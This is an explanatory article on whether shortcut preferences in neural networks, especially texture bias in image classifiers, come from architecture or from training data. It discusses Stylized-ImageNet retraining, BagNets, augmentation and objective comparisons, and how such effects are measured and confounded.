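# Architecture versus Training Data as the Source of Shortcut Preferences

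## What a shortcut preference is and how its sources can be told apart

A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights. Shortcut learning happens when a network picks up a rule that works on its training data but fails elsewhere. Researchers have found it in image recognition, language processing and agents that learn to play games. A long-running question is how much of it comes from the network's structure, called its architecture, and how much comes from the training examples.

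In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the shapes were in other places, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

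Position is the shortcut feature in this case, meaning that it predicts the label in training (or the reward, if the system learns to act) but stops doing so in other conditions. Shape is the core feature, the one the designer wants the model to rely on. A shortcut preference is a model's tendency to rely on the shortcut feature when the core feature would also fit the training data. "Preference" refers to which feature determines the model's answer when the two predict different answers, and does not imply that the model wants anything. Which feature counts as core depends on the purpose, so someone sorting pictures by layout would call position the core feature.

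Networks can learn shortcuts from photographs as well as from toy pictures. Most pictures of cows also show grass, so a network that recognises cows in a pasture can miss them on a beach, an example that comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). The equivalent failure in agents is goal misgeneralization, where an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

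### Why the training data leave the choice open

At least three rules sort the stars and moons correctly: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the correct labels. If the shape rule *f* and the position rule *g* satisfy *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) = *y* for every training example *x* with label *y*, they have the same loss, so the loss gives no reason to favour either.

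Testing on held-out examples from the same source does not help, because *f* and *g* agree on those too. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes modern vision models whose shortcuts stay hidden for this reason. Collecting more of the same data rarely helps either, because only examples on which the features predict different labels can distinguish the rules.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this situation underspecification and illustrate it with a textbook epidemic model that has two unknowns. β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example,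 with invented numbers, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. But the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second peaks below 5%. A fitting procedure still returns one pair of values, and which pair it returns depends on things like the starting value of *D* in the search.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the idea to a definition Tom Mitchell gave in 1980. A learner needs some inductive bias to generalise, because without any it would have no basis for answering on new examples and could only memorise. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) summarises the no-free-lunch theorem, by which every learner generalises better on some kinds of data than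 on others.

An inductive bias can forbid a rule outright or merely make it less likely. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) explains much of the behaviour of deep networks by the second kind of bias, in which a very flexible model has a soft preference for simpler solutions that fit the data. If a network finds position simpler to extract than shape, that preference leads it to use position as a shortcut.

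### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The network in the star-and-moon experiment was fully connected, meaning that each unit in a layer takes input from every unit in the layer below, and every connection has its own weight. A star at the top right therefore passes through different weights than a star at the bottom left, which makes position easy for the network to detect.

A convolutional network instead applies the same small filters at every position. A filter is a grid of weights that responds to a local pattern such as an edge. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) name the two assumptions this builds in: locality, meaning that the filter combines only neighbouring pixels, and translation invariance, meaning that it treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Later layers filter the output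 of earlier ones, so their units depend on larger regions of the image, called receptive fields. Geirhos and colleagues remark in a footnote that a convolutional network could not have taken the position shortcut. Elsewhere they write only that convolutions make location harder to use. That wording is safer because many convolutional networks end in fully connected layers that can recover some location information. The standard network in shortcut research is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

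A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to exchange information between every pair, so distant parts of an object can interact in the first layer. How much each patch contributes to the updated description of another depends on the image, whereas a convolutional filter stays the same for every image. Attention alone carries no information about patch order, so shuffling the patches only shuffles the outputs in the same way. Designers therefore attach a position code to each patch, and the network has to learn from its examples how neighbouring patches relate. This builds in weaker assumptions about images than convolution does and leaves more to be determined by the data.

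### What counts as architecture and what as data

The architectural prior is the part of the inductive bias that comes from the network's structure, such as its depth, its receptive field, and whether it uses convolution or attention. The data side covers the examples as the network receives them, including any data augmentation, which is the random crops, blurs, shifts and colour changes that engineers apply to them.

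Augmentation counts here as a change to the training data because it changes what the examples predict. Shifting pictures at random breaks the link between position and label, as a better collection of star pictures would have done. Convolution leaves that link in the data but makes it hard to exploit. Battaglia and colleagues instead list augmentation among the inductive biases, and Geirhos and colleagues put even the training data under that heading. They have a point, since an engineer who shifts every picture at random assumes that position does not matter, as does one who chooses convolution. But we have to keep the two kinds of change separate to ask which matters more.

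Several other influences belong to neither side:

- The objective is the quantity that training improves. The usual one for classification, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, according to Geirhos and colleagues.
- The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the weights. Its settings matter too: large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share.
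- The random seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples.
- Scale cuts across the division, because enlarging a network changes its architecture, enlarging its dataset changes the data, and developers often do both at once.

Random seeds deserve more attention than they usually get, because someone who compares one network of each architecture can mistake an effect of the seed for an effect of the architecture. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The same team trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, again differing only in their seeds, to judge how similar two sentences are. They then measured how closely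 each version's associations between gender and occupation matched American employment figures, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7.

### Measuring the preference

To find out which of two features a model relies on, an experimenter has to set them against each other. In vision the standard tool is the cue-conflict image, which has the shape of one class and the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, introduced it to compare networks with people, using pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The answer "cat" is a decision by shape, "elephant" is a decision by texture, and any other answer is neither. The score is

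shape bias = shape decisions ÷ (shape decisions + texture decisions)

Suppose a model sees 1,000 such images and classifies 120 by shape, 480 by texture and 400 as neither. Its shape bias is 120 ÷ (120 + 480), or 20%. The score excludes the other 400 images, which is one of the criticisms of it. These figures are invented but close to those in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), where a ResNet-50 chose the shape label for 11.7% of the images and the texture label for 48.4%, giving a shape bias of 19.5%.

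A network with a low score may prefer texture because texture indicates the label more reliably in the training photographs (its predictivity) or because the network extracts it more easily (its availability). The score alone cannot distinguish between these sources. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) made the distinction precise.

### Separating the two sources

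One way to tell the sources apart is to hold the architecture fixed and vary the data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) did this with chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Networks can identify an X-ray's source almost without error, partly from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The researchers trained the same convolutional network on different cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only the split of pneumonia cases between the two systems. They then tested the network on new X-rays from both systems and from a third, in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia,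 so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / National Institutes of Health | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The shortcut appeared and disappeared as the data changed, while the architecture stayed the same. The Indiana figures are rough, because that set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the widening gap is clear. In the skewed cohorts, the hospital added information that the lungs did not supply, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse on data like its own. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such cases, where using the shortcut improves the score, from ties, where two features fit the data equally well. The X-ray experiment shows that data can create a shortcut, but not which feature a network would use in a tie, or whether a different network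 would have relied less on the hospital.

To learn about the network, one holds the data fixed and varies the architecture, for instance by giving the same star-and-moon pictures to a fully connected and a convolutional network. That still leaves open whether the difference would survive on other data. A crossed design answers this by training every combination. Here is an invented one, with shape bias in the cells:

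| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 20% | 60% |
| Network B | 30% | 70% |

Moving from dataset 1 to dataset 2 adds 40 points for either network, and moving from network A to network B adds 10 points on either dataset. These are main effects, and here they add up. If the bottom right cell were 95% instead of 70%, the change of data would still add 40 points for network A but would add 65 for network B. That difference of 25 points is an interaction. The effect of architecture would then depend on the dataset, with a gain of 10 points on dataset 1 and 35 on dataset 2.

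One should expect architecture and training data to interact. Convolution guards against the position shortcut only if position predicts the label in training. If the stars and moons are scattered at random, a fully connected network has no position shortcut to learn, and that advantage of convolution disappears. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says more generally that one architecture's advantage over another depends heavily on the data and the task.

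Crossed designs take a lot of compute, because every cell needs its own training run and preferably several seeds. Downloading finished models and comparing their scores takes much less, but each model comes with its own training recipe, meaning everything in the procedure apart from the architecture and the raw dataset. This includes augmentation, objective, optimizer, regularization (penalties that keep the weights in check) and length of training. If a transformer scores higher than a convolutional network and also had stronger augmentation, the comparison confounds architecture with augmentation, and no statistical analysis of the two finished models can separate their effects.

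Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found a confound of this kind when they compared training objectives. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a method that learns from images without labels, had a shape bias of 37.0%, against 21.9% for the same architecture trained on labels. Augmentation, rather than the objective, could explain this gap, because SimCLR uses heavy augmentation and the labelled version reached 40.4% when the researchers gave it the same augmentation.

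Even a clean crossed design measures effects only over the range that the experimenter chose. In the X-ray study, the gap between home and Indiana was 0.007 with balanced hospitals and 0.258 with the most skewed ones, so a researcher who had tried only slightly uneven cohorts might have reported that the data hardly mattered. The choice of architectures can distort results in the same way, because two convolutional networks of similar depth differ less than a convolutional network and a transformer. There is also no common unit for comparing a change of network with a change from photographs to repainted photographs. A finding that data outweigh architecture, or the reverse, therefore applies to the particular networks and datasets tested.

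## Training the same network on stylized images

In 2018 the usual account of convolutional networks was that early layers find edges, later layers assemble them into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise objects from those parts. This account did not explain why networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, or why they did badly on sketches, which keep shape but drop texture. That year, Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict images to test which cue the networks relied on. They then retrained one of the networks on altered photographs to find out where its preference came from, and the debate over architecture and data largely starts with that experiment.

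### People and networks on the same images

The team first tried silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. A network trained on photographs may fail on such images simply because the input is unfamiliar, so the result is hard to interpret. A cue-conflict image looks more like a photograph and contains both shape and texture cues.

The team made the test images from 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. Animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur, and bottle textures were pictures filled with bottles. The team kept only pictures that all four test networks classified correctly, so that no network could fail on a combined image because it could not classify the originals. They then used a style-transfer program to apply the textures to the objects, which gave 1,280 images,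 80 per category. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

Across nine experiments, 97 people completed 48,560 trials. In each trial, a picture appeared for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. Ten people saw the cue-conflict images with neutral instructions. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. Another group, told to ignore shape and go by texture, still gave many shape answers.

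The networks mostly favored texture over shape. Shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. All four are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, yet their shape bias varies by about 26 points. Differences in architecture and training recipe may each explain part of that spread.

### How stylizing removes texture as a clue

If networks prefer texture because texture predicts the label in photographs, then removing that link should change the preference. Stylized-ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet made for this purpose. The procedure for each photograph is:

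1. Pick a painting at random from a collection of 79,434.
2. Pass the photograph and the painting through a trained network, which turns each into a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a grid recording how strongly some pattern appears at each position.
3. Give each feature map of the photograph the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the painting's corresponding map. Every value *x* becomes σ(painting) × (*x* − μ(photograph)) ÷ σ(photograph) + μ(painting).
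4. Turn the altered maps back into an image and keep the photograph's original label.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) explain in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* that this works because the mean and standard deviation of feature maps capture much of an image's style. Neither statistic depends on where anything is in the picture, so a lemur keeps its outline while its fur turns into brushwork. The painting is chosen independently of the label, so P(label | painting) = P(label), and the same brushwork is as likely to cover a truck as a lemur. The cue-conflict images were made with a different, slower style-transfer method, so a network could not do well on them merely by learning the quirks of the first method.

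Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. AlexNet and VGG-16 also moved towards shape. The team started from weights already trained on ordinary ImageNet because that gave better results. The new data therefore reversed a texture preference that the network already had. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that augmentations milder than repainting every picture also shift shape bias.

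A network can score high without using the whole outline. *Shape or Texture* (2021) reports that networks trained on stylized images do not classify by the entire object shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows test images in which the supposed texture cue carries shape information.

The shape preference came with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. The table compares four ways of training ResNet-50. The accuracies and corruption errors come from Geirhos and colleagues. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) measured the shape biases of all four versions. Corruption error counts mistakes on photographs with added noise, blur, snow and similar damage, relative to AlexNet's, so lower is better.

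| Training images | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21% | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylized | 81% | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 33% | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ordinary | 20% | 76.72% | 73.8 |

The last version did slightly better than the ordinary network on ImageNet and clearly better at locating objects in a second dataset, where it scored 75.1 compared with 70.7. Geirhos and colleagues named it Shape-ResNet, which is misleading. Training on stylized images did not give it a lasting preference for shape on this test, since its shape bias is no higher than the ordinary network's.

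### Limiting the network to small patches

Geirhos and colleagues used BagNets to check whether stylized images keep enough local detail for a network to do without shape. Brendel and Bethge presented this family of networks in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (2019). A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which 1×1 filters replace many of the 3×3 filters. A 1×1 filter takes input from a single position, so adding more of them does not widen the receptive field. In BagNet-9, each unit in the top layer depends on only 9×9 pixels of a 224×224 image.

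The network computes the evidence for every class from each patch separately, then averages it over the patches regardless of their positions. Brendel and Bethge point out that for such a model, a picture of five unconnected wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

BagNets do surprisingly well on ordinary photographs, partly by using shortcuts. Brendel and Bethge found that their BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the training photographs hold the fish up. BagNets do far worse on stylized images. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five top-ranked classes. Each network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on.

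| Network | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

This is a small crossed design, though it measures accuracy instead of preference. Going from ResNet-50 to BagNet-9 lowers accuracy by 22.9 points on ordinary images and 69.0 on stylized ones, an interaction of about 46 points. Restricting the network to small patches does much more harm when the patches contain little information about the label. BagNet-9 still beats the 0.5% expected from guessing on stylized images, perhaps because a small patch can contain an informative piece of outline.

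Training on stylized images changed which feature ResNet-50 preferred. The BagNets' architecture prevents them from using overall shape, even when the training data strongly favors it.

### Whether the architecture is neutral

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". The retraining supports "not by design" in one sense, because it shows that ResNet-50's architecture does not prevent it from learning a shape preference, but it does not show that the architecture is neutral. Texture hardly predicts the label on Stylized-ImageNet, so a network would have to learn shape whether or not its architecture strongly biased it towards texture. Testing for such a bias requires data in which both cues predict the label.

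Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, report that a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images gave shape answers 81.37% of the time. After fine-tuning (further training) on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it gave texture answers 79.7% of the time. Training on photographs moved the network back to texture even though it could already classify by shape.

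This does not show that architecture is the source either, because texture and shape do not predict the labels of photographs equally well. The BagNets show how well local detail predicts ImageNet labels, and the network trained on stylized images classifies 16 percentage points fewer photographs correctly than the ordinary one. The ordinary network may prefer texture because it is more predictive, more available to the network, or both. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar texture bias in a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, another large photograph collection. A peculiarity of ImageNet is therefore less likely to be the cause, but the bias could still come from the convolutional architecture, from photographs in general, or from both.

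Mummadi and colleagues took a small ResNet trained on ordinary photographs, froze its filters, and retrained only the normalization parameters (which scale and shift each feature map) on stylized images. This raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 test images. A network that had trained all its layers on stylized images and then on a mixture of stylized and ordinary images reached 144. The ordinary network must therefore have already been extracting a good deal of shape information but giving it little weight, and in this case at least, the stylized data mostly changed the weighting of existing features.

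### Why stylized training improves robustness

Geirhos and colleagues also argued that a preference for shape makes networks robust, because noise, rain and snow disturb textures easily but leave outlines fairly stable. Their results fit this only loosely. The network trained only on stylized images had by far the strongest shape bias but about the same corruption error as the ordinary network, and mixed training gave the best result, with a shape bias of 33%. One point in the argument's favour is that the stylized-trained network was much less accurate on clean photographs, so corruption reduced its accuracy less.

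A fairer test needs networks that are equally accurate on clean images. Mummadi and colleagues ran one in 2021, using 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. All versions reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs. The study added edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings computed from the photographs that keep contours and remove texture. Every version except the first below trained on the images listed and then on a mixture that included ordinary photographs.

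| Training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 11 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Edge maps quadrupled the shape answers but made the network slightly less robust. They also raised shape bias without improving robustness in ResNet-50 and two other convolutional architectures. The blended images gave the best robustness with only 22 shape answers. Every version that included stylization was more robust than both versions that did not, and taking the styles from other photographs worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization helps because it is a strong augmentation that varies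 the appearance of images while keeping them close to natural ones, and that the shape bias is a by-product.

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) object that a line drawing is a poor stand-in for shape, because edges alone may give little information when something partly hides the object. They instead trained ResNet-50 with each of 39 ordinary augmentations and came to much the same conclusion. A higher shape bias usually went with better accuracy on sketches and other changes of style, but with worse accuracy under noise and blur. One of their five style tests is the cue-conflict set itself, so some of the link between shape bias and accuracy on style changes may be built in.

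Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes chosen to mislead the network, also fits poorly with the shape explanation. Chen and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 70%, while accuracy on damaged images fell from 57% to 49%. GoogLeNet showed the same pattern, though AlexNet became more robust. The evidence for the augmentation account is stronger for noise, blur and weather than for sketches and silhouettes, which have little texture and where relying on shape plausibly helps.

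### Training on both cues

A different response was to stop treating texture as the enemy. A lemon and an orange have nearly the same shape, and a network that ignores texture will confuse them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, made cue-conflict images out of pairs of training photographs, for instance a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon, and varied only the labels. One version of the network learned to answer "chimpanzee", another "lemon", and a third had to divide its answer according to

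label = 0.8 × (shape label) + 0.2 × (texture label)

With the divided label, the loss penalizes a network for missing the lemon if it predicts "chimpanzee" with certainty, and penalizes it even more if it predicts "lemon" with certainty. The loss is lowest when the network detects both.

All versions also trained on ordinary photographs. For ResNet-50, the divided labels raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9% and cut corruption error from 75.0 to 67.5. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 28.4% on sketches and from 74.6% to 75.8% on recognising materials, a task that depends on texture. Shape labels alone improved accuracy on sketches but reduced it on materials.

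Because the images were the same in all three versions, this experiment isolates the effect of the labels. Gavrikov and Keuper later measured the shape bias of the resulting ResNet-50s and found 28% with shape labels, 20% with texture labels and 26% with divided labels, against 21% for an ordinary network. These differences are small compared with the jump from 22% to 81%, likely because Li and colleagues used separate normalization layers for the photographs and the cue-conflict images, and tested with the photograph layers. If normalization plays a large part in how a network weights shape against texture, as the experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests, the separate layers would have kept training on cue-conflict images from changing that weighting for photographs.

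These experiments date from when ResNets were the standard image networks. Later studies compared many models at once, and their results depended heavily on which models they included. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) found that shape bias rose with ImageNet accuracy across 624 models, with a correlation of 0.45. Gavrikov and Keuper, however, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training and found that the more shape-biased networks were less accurate on ordinary photographs. They kept the architecture fixed because they suspected that differences between architectures were producing some of the earlier correlations.

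Stylization was still used in 2025, mainly to augment training data. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies it to networks that label every pixel of an image, and cites the edge-map result as evidence that shape bias does not necessarily make a network robust. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) applies it to computer-generated training images, and still gives the original explanation that stylized images improve robustness by forcing the network to recognise shapes.

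## Varying augmentation, objective and architecture in turn

Training on stylized images can reverse a network's texture preference, but these images are an extreme kind of training data, and training on them reveals little about the other candidate causes. Hermann and Kornblith (2019) compared those causes side by side in *Exploring the Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*. In the final 2020 version, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith concluded that the training data matter most.

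### Whether shape is harder to learn

If convolution makes texture easier to extract than shape, a convolutional network should need more examples or more time to learn shape. To test this, the team trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images that each had a shape label and a texture label. They trained one copy of each network to predict shape and another to predict texture, and repeated this with between 5% and 100% of the training images.

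They used three sets of images, because "texture" can mean several things. The first was the cue-conflict set. The second contained photographs with added noise, fog or blur, where the kind of damage counted as the texture and the object as the shape. The third contained Navon figures, which the psychologist David Navon introduced in the 1970s to study how people process whole scenes and details. Each figure is a large letter made of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little Ts, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture.

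Both networks learned shape at least as easily as texture. AlexNet usually needed less data to do well on shape, and on the cue-conflict images and the Navon figures its accuracy on shape also rose faster during training.

The Navon result is the cleanest of the three. Both tasks use the same 26 letters and differ only in scale, so neither cue is richer or better drawn. The cue-conflict images are less balanced. People told by Geirhos and colleagues to go by texture named the right texture only 14.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. Style transfer renders many textures badly, which may have made shape easier to identify. The style-transfer program also relies on a network trained on ImageNet. The Navon figures were made without any network, but their weakness is that they look nothing like photographs.

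The team ran the same test on BagNet-17, one of the networks limited to small patches. It learned texture more easily than shape on both the cue-conflict images and the Navon figures. This confirms that the shape task requires more than local detail. It also means that architecture matters, because a convolutional network with a small enough receptive field has trouble learning shape, though an ordinary one does not.

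Hermann, Chen and Kornblith take the test as evidence against a built-in bias towards texture. It is good evidence against the strong version of that claim, that shape is hard for convolutional networks to learn. But each network had only one useful cue, because texture doesn't predict the label when the labels follow shape. A network that can learn either cue alone may still favour one when both predict the label, as they do in photographs.

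### Random crops and other augmentations

Nearly everyone who trains on ImageNet uses random crops, which cover between 8% and 100% of each training image and are resized to a standard size. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 19.5% when trained this way and 28.4% when trained on the centre of each image. The proposed reason is that a small crop of a cat often contains plenty of fur but only part of the outline, so random cropping makes shape a less reliable clue while leaving texture about as reliable.

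Two further results fit this explanation. When the team raised the minimum crop size in steps from 8% to 64% of the image, shape bias rose and ImageNet accuracy fell. Inception-ResNet v2, a larger convolutional network, gave more shape answers with centre crops than with random crops at every stage of training, though its best accuracy was 77.3% instead of 80.3%.

The researchers then added other augmentations one at a time when training a ResNet-50 on centre crops, applying each to half of the training images. The table shows shape and texture answers as shares of all cue-conflict images.

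| Augmentation | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 45.1% | 25.2% | 69.7% |
| Quarter and half turns | 11.3% | 47.9% | 19.1% | 70.7% |
| Masking out a square | 12.1% | 47.4% | 20.3% | 71.5% |
| Edge filter | 14.4% | 42.9% | 25.1% | 52.4% |
| Blur | 17.4% | 41.5% | 29.6% | 68.6% |
| Colour distortion | 19.9% | 39.9% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
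| Noise | 23.2% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 67.7% |

The network tended to rely less on whichever cue the augmentation made less reliable. Blur, colour distortion and noise degrade surface detail but leave outlines mostly intact, and all three raised shape bias. Rotating an image or masking part of it interferes with the outline or its orientation, and both lowered shape bias. The edge filter was an exception, since it removes most surface detail but did not change shape bias, and it lowered accuracy by 17 points.

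The effects also add up. The team started from the standard recipe with random crops and added colour distortion, blur, noise, larger crops, stronger augmentation and finally longer training. Together, these changes raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% and lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. The architecture stayed the same, and unlike stylization, none of these augmentations adds texture from another object or painting.

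The reason for the loss of accuracy is less clear. A NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and colleagues' paper suggested that ImageNet may be a poor dataset for learning to recognise objects, since networks seem to do well on it by using texture and other cues that do not require finding the object. A more mundane possibility is that a network that spends much of its training on noisy, discoloured pictures does slightly worse on ImageNet's clean test pictures, whatever cue it relies on.

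The amount of accuracy lost for a given gain in shape bias varies. Colour distortion alone raised shape bias by 8 points without lowering accuracy. Among the 48 ResNet-50s that Gavrikov and Keuper measured, one trained with two augmentation methods combined, DeepAugment and AugMix, had a shape bias of 52% and an accuracy of 75.8%, barely below the ordinary network's 76.15%.

Heavy augmentation does not always favour shape, either. The most accurate network in that collection, at 80.3%, had a shape bias of only 17%, and the most texture-biased network, with a shape bias of 13%, was also more accurate than the ordinary one. Both were trained with modern recipes that blend pairs of photographs or paste a patch of one onto another. These recipes also change the optimizer and the length of training, so the low scores may not be due to the augmentation alone. Still, the type of augmentation matters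 a good deal, and "more augmentation" does not adequately describe what raised the score in the 2020 study.

### The training objective

ImageNet labels separate more than a hundred breeds of dog, many with similar outlines, so perhaps predicting those labels pushes networks towards texture. To test this, the team compared labelled training with objectives that need no labels. In the rotation task, the network has to work out whether a picture has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In the exemplar task, it learns to give similar descriptions to differently cropped or greyed copies of one photograph. The researchers then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top with the ordinary labels to measure shape bias in the usual way.

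| Objective | AlexNet shape bias | ResNet-50 shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels | 29.8% | 21.9% |
| Rotation | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Exemplar | 29.9% | 14.4% |

This small experiment crosses objective with architecture. Rotation gives the highest score for both networks, and AlexNet scores 8 to 16 points higher than ResNet-50 under every objective. In a statistical model that controlled for objective and image, the odds of a shape answer were about 2.8 times as high for AlexNet as for ResNet-50. However, part of the gap may come from differences in training recipe, because the team trained the AlexNets itself but took pretrained ResNet-50s from a public collection.

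Rotation's high score also overstates how much it improved shape recognition. For ResNet-50, rotation raised shape answers only from 13.5% to 14.2% of images, while texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. The score is a ratio, so it rose mainly because the network got worse at texture. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.8% to 44.4%.

A labelled network trained with SimCLR's augmentations did better than SimCLR, which had looked like a stronger case for the objective. The labelled network gave 23.1% shape answers, up from 13.5% for the ordinary network, and its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher. The rest of its training also matched SimCLR's, which ran for 1,000 passes through the data. Longer training may therefore account for some of the gain over the ordinary network, but it cannot explain why the labelled network did better than SimCLR.

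Another conference reviewer pointed out that these comparisons are weakened by training the new classifiers on top of the frozen layers with standard flips and crops. If the frozen layers hold both shape and texture information, a classifier trained that way may favor texture regardless of the first objective, which would hide some of that objective's effect. The reviewer suggested retraining the classifiers with the stronger augmentations.

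Later measurements by Gavrikov and Keuper also suggest that the objective matters little. They tested six versions of ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR's successor and related methods, and found shape biases from 18% to 33%, against 21% for ordinary training. All of these methods use heavy augmentation, so the low scores don't fit a simple explanation based on augmentation well either. The two lowest scores came from methods that train on many small crops, which would favour texture if the explanation of the random-crop effect is right.

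Optimizer settings also affected shape bias. The team trained ResNet-50 on 16 broad ImageNet categories with a grid of settings, three runs for each, and found that a higher learning rate (larger steps when adjusting the weights) gave more shape answers and a higher shape bias. Settings with similar accuracy could differ widely in shape bias, so tuning a network for accuracy alone leaves its cue preference more or less to chance. The researchers suggest that large steps make training noisier, which may work somewhat like adding noise to the pictures.

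### The architecture

The team compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that uses local attention in place of every convolutional layer, to test whether convolution itself causes texture bias. In local attention, each position takes in information from a neighbourhood of positions, here 7×7, and the weight of each neighbour depends on its content as well as its place. With the same training settings, the attention network had a shape bias of 20.2% and the convolutional one 23.2%.

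A gap of three points is too small to mean much, because three ResNet-50s trained on centre crops for different experiments in the study, with small differences in code and settings, had shape biases of 25.2%, 25.9% and 28.4%. But the comparison is narrower than its label, "attention vs. convolution", implies. Local attention drops the fixed filters but keeps the restriction to neighbouring positions, which is the more plausible source of a texture bias. Vision transformers remove that restriction because their attention spans the whole image.

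The CORnet models are modelled on the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Since people go by shape, these networks might do so too. The simplest, CORnet-Z, had a shape bias of 14.9%. CORnet-R, which has recurrent connections that feed a layer's output back into it, reached 36.7%. CORnet-S, which best matched brain recordings and the behaviour of people and monkeys, scored 20.3%. Resembling the brain by that measure evidently does not give a network a human-like preference for shape. The recurrent connections may have helped CORnet-R, but the team tested finished models and did not isolate any one feature.

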